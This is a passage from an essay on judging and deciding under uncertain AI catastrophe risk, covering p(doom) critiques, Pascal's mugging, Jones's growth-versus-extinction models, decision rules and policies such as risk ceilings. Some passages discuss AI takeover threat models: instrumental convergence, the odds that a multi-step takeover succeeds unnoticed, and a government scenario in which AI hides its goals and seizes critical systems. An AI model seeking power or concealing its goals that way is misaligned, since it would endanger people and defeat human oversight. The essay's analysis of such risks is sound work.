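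One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed a similar inconsistency. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The reader asked how they could be confident about what would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer a related objection by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their numbers first. That may be a good principle for a democracy, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

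*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 critique in Breakthrough Journal, recommends examining the actual paths to catastrophe and the assumptions behind any precise-looking figure. Unlike a bare p(doom), Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent is built from six premises, so readers who reject the total can see which premise they disagree with.

### What physics rules out

Physical laws would apply to a superintelligence too, so they limit even futures that nobody has imagined. No machine can create energy from nothing or send anything faster than light. A superintelligence built in 2030 could not affect anything more than 20 light years away by 2050. That region contains roughly a hundred star systems, in a galaxy of more than a hundred billion stars.

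Energy limits growth as well. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries nearly 9,000 times as much. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 460 years. At the 18 percent a year of Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, it would take about 55 years, although output might grow faster than energy use if the economy became more efficient. Because physical growth has limits, the line for limitless wealth on the Dallas chart can't be right as drawn.

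These physical limits rule out infinite outcomes, but they are too loose to settle the argument between doomers and boosters. An economy thousands of times the size of today's would fit within them and would be rich enough to satisfy any booster. Killing everyone would also fit within them, since a virus copies itself using its victims' bodies and so would take very little energy to spread.

Economics can set tighter limits if we assume more. For example, Jones calculates that infinite software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer. This holds only while people and machines still have to do everything else at the old pace, which boosters expect AI to change.

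### Predicting a stronger player

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought a superhuman intelligence would make the future impossible to predict. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected such an intelligence within 30 years and described science-fiction writers who felt an "opaque wall across the future". To write convincingly about a mind much greater than our own, or forecast its actions, we would have to be as clever as it was.

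Yudkowsky has replied that we can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps, a point he and Soares also make using the chess engine Stockfish. An amateur playing the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov can expect to lose without being able to guess his moves. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can expect to get there without knowing which turns the friend will take.

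Both predictions rely on knowing the goal. Kasparov wants to checkmate his opponent, and the friend wants to reach the airport. If the friend might be going anywhere, knowing that he drives well won't help the visitor predict where the car will stop. Doomers address this problem with instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI would want power whatever else it wanted. A booster can also reason from a goal to an outcome, and expect a superintelligence that wants to cure cancer to find a cure, although nobody can say how.

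The prediction about chess also relies on a long record of games. Under the chess rating system, someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent, and someone rated 800 points above should score about 99 percent. The ratings can predict chess results because players earned them by playing chess. No comparable rating exists for taking over the world. The closest evidence comes from tests of separate skills such as hacking and persuasion, and we don't know how those skills would combine.

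Skill doesn't always decide the result, either. A competent child can draw with the best player at noughts and crosses, because the game leaves no room for greater skill. In chess, a grandmaster with plenty of time would expect to beat the best program if it began without its queen. People would start a contest with AI in control of the power stations, the factories and the armies, which is a much greater advantage than a queen. But they could lose that advantage by handing over control for profit, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

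A takeover might also depend more on reliability than on skill. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, observes that today's AI agents are far more capable than dependable. Waymo instead put reliability ahead of capability in its driverless taxis. They started on the new, sunny streets of suburban Phoenix after more than a decade of development, and by June 2026 they had driven over 270 million miles with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If a takeover required 100 steps in a row and an AI completed each one 99 percent of the time, it would succeed in only 37 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it would succeed in 90 percent. Mistakes matter less, though, if nobody notices them and the AI can try again.

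Skorburg thinks this gap protects people for now and will eventually close. Scott Alexander expects the same of AI's uneven abilities. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he accepts that AI will for a time be better than people at many things and worse at others, but he argues that if it keeps improving, even its weakest abilities will eventually exceed ours. If he is right about every ability that matters, and if people have also given up their material advantage, the comparison with Kasparov becomes a good one. For now, it is a prediction about an AI that doesn't yet exist, under conditions we only partly understand.

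### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

Physicists once put a limit on a catastrophe without precedent, when they worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the possibility at a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942. He feared that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that each fusion would heat the air enough to cause more. Bethe's calculation soon reassured his colleagues, and Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report.

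Nobody had measured exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three men assumed a rate that they called extravagant. Even at that rate, burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than it gained it, at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at the worst point the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb then under consideration could heat a large enough volume of air to that temperature. Even if one could, another energy loss, which they had left out of the ratio, made a chain reaction impossible.

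This worked because the whole danger depended on one ratio, the energy lost to the energy gained. A reaction that loses more energy than it gains dies out whatever else happens, so Konopinski and his colleagues didn't need to imagine how the disaster would unfold, list the alternatives or find a past case.

Cunningham and colleagues asked a similar question about AI when they estimated whether each improvement in algorithms leads to enough further improvement to keep progress accelerating. But they had to guess one of their three numbers and could not use a worst case instead, because nobody knows how large that number could be. An answer would also limit only the speed of AI progress, and no one has found a ratio that determines whether people would keep control.

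A careful calculation can still be wrong. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. Their arithmetic may have been perfect, but they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

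Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained how to allow for such mistakes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety of particle colliders as their main case. A calculation gives the risk only if its theory, its model and its arithmetic are all correct. The overall risk is therefore:

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

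A safety report might put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and the risk would then be 1 in 100, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's figure. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the overall risk. It would be better to look for errors, or for a second argument that shares no assumptions with the first. If two independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both would be flawed in only one case in a million.

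The correction applies to anyone who is very confident about AI. In November 2026 the investor and podcast host Prakash Narayanan (not Arvind Narayanan) told the interviewer Liron Shapira that the chance of doom by 2050 was "literally zero", and not even 1 in 100,000. Narayanan's reason, according to Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, is that no single AI could get far ahead in a market with many competitors. He also gives a 5 percent chance that by 2050 every human will have swapped their body for a silicon one, which some people would call doom. Yudkowsky, at the other extreme, puts the chance of doom at 99.5 percent if anyone builds a superintelligence. The table applies the formula to all three claims, using invented figures for the chance of a flaw and the risk that would remain.

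| Risk according to the argument | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Zero | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.5% | 1 in 10 | 10% | 91% |
| 99.5% | 1 in 2 | 10% | 55% |

To defend a final risk estimate of zero, Prakash Narayanan would have to be certain that his argument about competition has no flaw, or that AI would be harmless even if it had one. Yudkowsky's position requires nearly as much certainty. Even if his argument would prove doom if it were sound, and the risk would be 10 percent if it weren't, he could reach 99.5 percent only if the chance of a flaw was below about 1 in 180. That would be an impressively low error rate for published calculations in physics. His argument concerns machines that nobody has built, and able people who have studied it still disagree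 about several of its steps.

Bostrom has long advised people to include the chance of their own error when they estimate a risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor quote him with approval. They add that no model can calculate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so the estimate is always partly a guess. For AI, people disagree as much about what the risk would be if an argument failed as they do about the argument itself. Adjusting for error can therefore show that a very confident person should be less confident, but it can't determine what probability they should adopt instead.

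## How should people decide when the extremes cannot be ruled out?

People can think a scenario is improbable and still give it a lot of weight in a decision. A homeowner who thinks a fire is very unlikely still buys insurance. The reverse also happens, since a smoker who thinks lung cancer is quite likely may keep smoking. Even a perfectly accurate p(doom) would therefore not be enough to determine what a government should do about the risk.

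### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is its average result, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. If a $300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $300. An owner who pays $400 for insurance loses $100 on average, but most owners pay because losing a home would be far more than 750 times as bad as losing $400. Economists therefore usually add up utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for people, instead of money.

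When outcomes are weighted by their probability, a vast loss can outweigh everything else even if it is unlikely. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 100,000 lives. The second lowers the chance that all eight billion people die from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, which saves 800,000 lives on average, although it will almost certainly make no difference. If the government also counts a trillion people who might live in the future, lowering the probability of extinction by one in ten million would do as much good as the first programme.

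In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price argues that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention. He criticises commentators who dismiss extinction by AI as "purely hypothetical" for overlooking this. But if the required probability keeps falling as the stakes rise, someone could meet it just by describing a big enough disaster.

### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009) turned this problem, which Yudkowsky had raised two years earlier, into a dialogue called *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times the money tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps 1 in 1,000 and refuses. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal gives this a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, which makes the offer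 worth 1,000 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet.

The mugger has produced no evidence, and if Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised a bigger reward. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants only a pint of beer and no longer needs to claim magical powers. He argues that everyday actions have a minuscule chance of affecting humanity's long-term future, which is hard to deny.

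People could ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, but small risks add up. An American's chance of dying in a crash on a typical car journey is well below one in a million, so someone who applied the threshold to each journey would not bother with a seat belt. Over a lifetime, though, the chance of dying in a crash is roughly 1 in 100.

Another proposal is to limit how much value any outcome can have. If nothing could be worth more than a billion happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth a millionth of a day. But with any limit, extra lives hardly count once an outcome's value is close to it. If the limit were low enough, the deaths of eight billion people would be little worse than the deaths of one billion.

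Pascal could also become more sceptical as the promised reward grows. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Pascal already does this early in the dialogue, when he says he would trust the mugger much less to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. If his credence falls at least as fast as the reward rises, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. The economist Robin Hanson suggested assigning a lower probability to any claim that puts one person in a position to affect enormous numbers of others. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could lead people to reject such a claim even when it was probable enough to act on.

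Tiny chances may also cancel out. The chance that Pascal will be rewarded for handing over his wallet may be offset by the chance that the next stranger in the alley is a wizard who rewards people for keeping theirs. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations when he plans for future muggers.

None of these proposals justifies ignoring a 5 or 10 percent chance of catastrophe, which is far above any sensible threshold. People take precautions against much smaller risks every time they fly. Preventing the catastrophe would be worthwhile even without counting future generations. One person's chance of making the difference may still be tiny, but EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares this to voting in an election, where a single vote rarely decides the result and we don't usually think the voter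 has been tricked.

An estimate that nobody can defend is more like the mugger's promise. Suppose a doomer gives a figure of 10 percent, can't justify it, and falls back on saying that the chance must be at least one in a million, which is enough when everyone's life is at stake. The argument now depends entirely on the size of the stakes. A booster could reply that the chance of humanity dying out in a pandemic that only a superintelligence could have stopped is also at least one in a million. To choose between the two arguments, we need evidence that one danger is more probable than the other. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that p(doom) estimates present vague fears as measurements therefore matters here too, even though the usual estimates are not tiny.

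### What is a 1 percent risk worth?

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies their method to AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. Covid-19 posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mostly by staying home and doing less.

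How much to spend also depends on how much the spending would help. Jones starts with a rough calculation in which 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by only 0.01 percent of its current level. He multiplies that effectiveness (0.01) by the risk (1 percent) and the value of the average American's remaining life (180 years of consumption), and gets spending of 1.8 percent of GDP. His full model, with more optimistic assumptions about how much spending lowers the risk, gives 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade. If the risk is 0.5 percent, it still gives 8.3 percent. Neither figure includes the value of future generations.

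Stanford GSB (2026) reports his minimum as 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Some of his scenarios justify spending nothing, mainly those where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars buys, so the exact percentages mean little. But the calculation shows that people can support large spending on safety without believing that doom is nearly certain or caring about trillions of descendants.

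### Jones's model of growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) had earlier asked whether people should use a dangerous AI at all. In his simplest model, each year that people run the AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth it has gained. Jones made up the risk figure, and he chose a very high growth rate to be generous about AI's benefits.

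People should keep the AI running as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average annual consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they value extra consumption less and extra life more, and they should stop the AI when it reaches 10.

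How soon the ratio reaches the stopping point depends on people's risk aversion, which economists write as γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. When it is 2, each doubling helps half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much. With a γ of 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. But if the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1, they should stop when the ratio reaches 5. Americans have already passed that level, so they should never switch the AI on.

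In a second version, people run the whole risk at once, on the day they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking for each benefit.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
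| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The limit falls so sharply between the first two rows because a γ above 1 puts a ceiling on how good consumption can make life. Jones (2025) illustrates the idea in a set of slides by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. Suppose death scores 0 and the average American's present life scores 6. With a γ of 2, even infinite consumption raises the score only to 7. Risking death for that gain makes sense only if the chance of dying is below one in seven, or 14 percent. Ordinary growth would bring people part of the way to 7 anyway, which halves the limit to about 7 percent. When γ is exactly 1 there is no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death.

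Longer lives raise the limit because that ceiling doesn't apply to them. In the model, a death from cancer counts the same as a death caused by AI, so a large enough cut in ordinary deaths can offset a risk of extinction. If the AI researchers' median estimate of 10 percent is right and γ is 2, the risk is twice what fast growth alone would justify, but only a third of what fast growth and a halved death rate would justify. Boosters therefore have a much stronger case if they promise cures rather than wealth.

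In Chad Jones's model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people would disagree. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* complained that the model leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it.

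Giving the future more weight doesn't necessarily lower the risk that Jones's model justifies. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, it lowers the limit from 7 to 3 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, it raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. It is hard to believe that concern for future generations should lead anyone to accept a nine in ten chance of extinction. Part of the explanation is that Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean an ever larger population. But even in a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

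### The cost of waiting

Jones compares using AI with never using it. He accepts that it may be best to wait until people have made AI safer, but some people whom AI could have saved would die during the delay. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve the death rate as soon as it arrived, about 30 million more people, or nearly 0.4 percent of humanity, would die for each year of delay. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

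Someone who expects a year of safety research to cut the risk by a tenth should therefore wait if they put the risk at 10 percent, because the delay removes a full percentage point. If they put it at 1 percent, they should go ahead, because the delay removes only a tenth of a point. This calculation favors boosters because it omits the time needed to test new treatments and for hospitals to adopt them. It also leaves out future generations, which many people would consider the main reason to wait.

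Delay would also postpone economic growth, which matters most to the poor. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, compared with 6 for the average American. By Jones's reasoning, that person should accept much more risk for the sake of growth. People in poor countries might reasonably want AI sooner than Americans do, although American companies and officials will make most of the decisions.

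### Rules that need no probabilities

If people can't agree on probabilities, they can still compare how each policy would turn out in each possible future. The scores in this table are invented and run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Regret is the difference between a policy's score in a given future and the best score available in that future.

| What happens | Full speed: score | Slow and test: score | Full speed: regret | Slow and test: regret |
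|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes little | 50 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Very capable AI stays under control | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Very capable AI escapes control | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Worst result | 0 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The worst-case rule picks "slow and test", the policy with the highest worst score (40 rather than 0). The least-regret rule picks "full speed", the policy with the smallest maximum regret (40 rather than 50). A government could instead look for a policy that does tolerably well in every future. If it sets the minimum score at 40, only "slow and test" passes.

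People can use these rules without agreeing on probabilities, but they still have to agree on how good or bad each outcome is. A doomer would score extinction at −1,000 rather than 0. The largest regret from going at full speed would then be 1,040, and the least-regret rule would favour slowing down. The change would also matter to someone who uses expected value. With the original score, slowing down is the better choice if the chance of losing control is above 41 percent, assuming the remaining probability is divided equally between the first two futures. With the doomer's score, that threshold falls to 2.6 percent.

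The worst-case rule gives the same answer whether the chance of losing control is one in two or one in a quadrillion. Pascal's mugger could exploit this by inventing a terrible future, so anyone who uses the rule must first decide which futures are serious possibilities. A booster could add a future in which the careful country falls behind and a reckless rival builds a superintelligence that escapes control. Both policies would then have a worst score of 0, and the rule would no longer favor either.

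Under the least-regret rule, adding another policy can change which of the original policies is preferred, even if their scores stay the same. Suppose stopping all AI development would score 90 in the future where AI would otherwise escape control, and 0 in the other two. The largest regret would then be 90 for full speed, 50 for "slow and test" and 100 for stopping, so "slow and test" would replace full speed as the preferred policy.

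### Planning for several futures

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five futures to test their plans against. By design, it does not estimate how likely each one is. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI has little effect on the economy. In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but freely available models lead to widespread misuse. In "Augmented Growth", the economy booms and people keep their jobs. In "Transformation Economy", only half the workers AI replaces find new jobs. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work, hides its goals and gains control of critical systems.

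A finance ministry could use these futures to test a plan that relies on income tax. The plan should work in Augmented Growth, where unemployment is stable and wages rise. It would fail in Transformation Economy, where tax revenue falls, welfare costs rise and most of the profits go abroad. Spending on cyber defence would be useful in all five futures, because AI helps attackers in each. The ministry can learn this without estimating how likely any of the futures is.

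For the first edition, officials combined the extremes of five uncertainties to get 32 possible futures, cut the list to 13, and asked experts to vote for the five that were most diverse and informative. The five scenarios are therefore not a random sample of what might happen, so counting them can't show how likely an outcome is. A plan that works in all five could still fail in another.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths for AI progress, from a stall to an acceleration, to help governments plan. It is a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and does not represent the OECD's official view.

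Economists took the same approach to preparing for job losses. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI might bring a bigger transformation than the Industrial Revolution, in far less time. Korinek, one of the four organisers, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

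The most informative part of the statement is its list of signatories. It includes Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years, and Cowen, who doubts that anyone can foresee the effects of AI. They could agree with Korinek about the need to prepare without agreeing with him about what will happen. The statement's limited demands also made agreement easier. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* notes that the statement contains no specific policies or timelines, and that all its predictions are hedged with words such as "may" and "could". The signatories might well have disagreed about a specific policy, such as a tax on AI companies.

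### Triggers, ceilings and resilience

A government can also decide now what it will do if something happens later. For example, it could pass a law that extends unemployment benefits automatically once unemployment reaches 7 percent. People who expect mass unemployment and people who don't could both support the law, because it would cost almost nothing if the sceptics were right.

AI companies make similar commitments when they promise stronger safeguards for any model whose abilities pass a certain threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It didn't need to estimate the probability of an attack. But these commitments depend on accurate tests of a model's abilities, and the Government Office for Science expects AI systems to become harder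 to evaluate as they grow more capable. People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as METR did when it found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had crossed an early-warning threshold. And companies can later change the thresholds they set for themselves.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has proposed that independent assessors cap the existential risk that each leading company could run, for example at 1 percent a month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both to enforce such a cap and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up. He takes his figures from the AI Futures Project, which estimates a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed.

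In Gan's example, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company used all its computing for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months devoted entirely to it would not be enough, and the regulator would have to break one of the two promises.

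Gan proposes that the company do safety research first and then follow its original development schedule. Computing capacity quadruples every year in his model, so a company that starts a year late can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and use more of the rest for safety. In the cautious version, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have got from AI over five years, including all of it in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version that starts with seven and a half months of it reduces the five-year loss to 4.1 percent.

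These numbers are no more reliable than the guesses they rest on. The guarantee has to hold at the lowest productivity of safety research that the regulator can't rule out, which makes it a form of the worst-case rule. If the regulator can't rule out that safety research achieves nothing, no policy can fulfill both promises. Regulators could avoid assigning a probability to that possibility, but they would still have to decide whether to take it seriously.

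In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to absorb and recover from harms whose form nobody can predict. They favour policies that would help whether or not their own view of AI is right, such as better cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers and requirements to report incidents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because a single failure could then do much more damage. Most of what they recommend would be worth doing for other reasons, so people who follow it would lose little if they turned out to be wrong about AI.

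Resilience suits disasters that people can survive and learn from. Retraining schemes and unemployment benefits can improve after a bad start, and hospitals can restore their computers after an attack. Yudkowsky and others who expect a superintelligence to win its first conflict with humanity would say there will be no recovery to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong defences would stop most failures from growing that large. The two sides could agree on better cyber defences, but not on whether to limit who may build the most powerful models.
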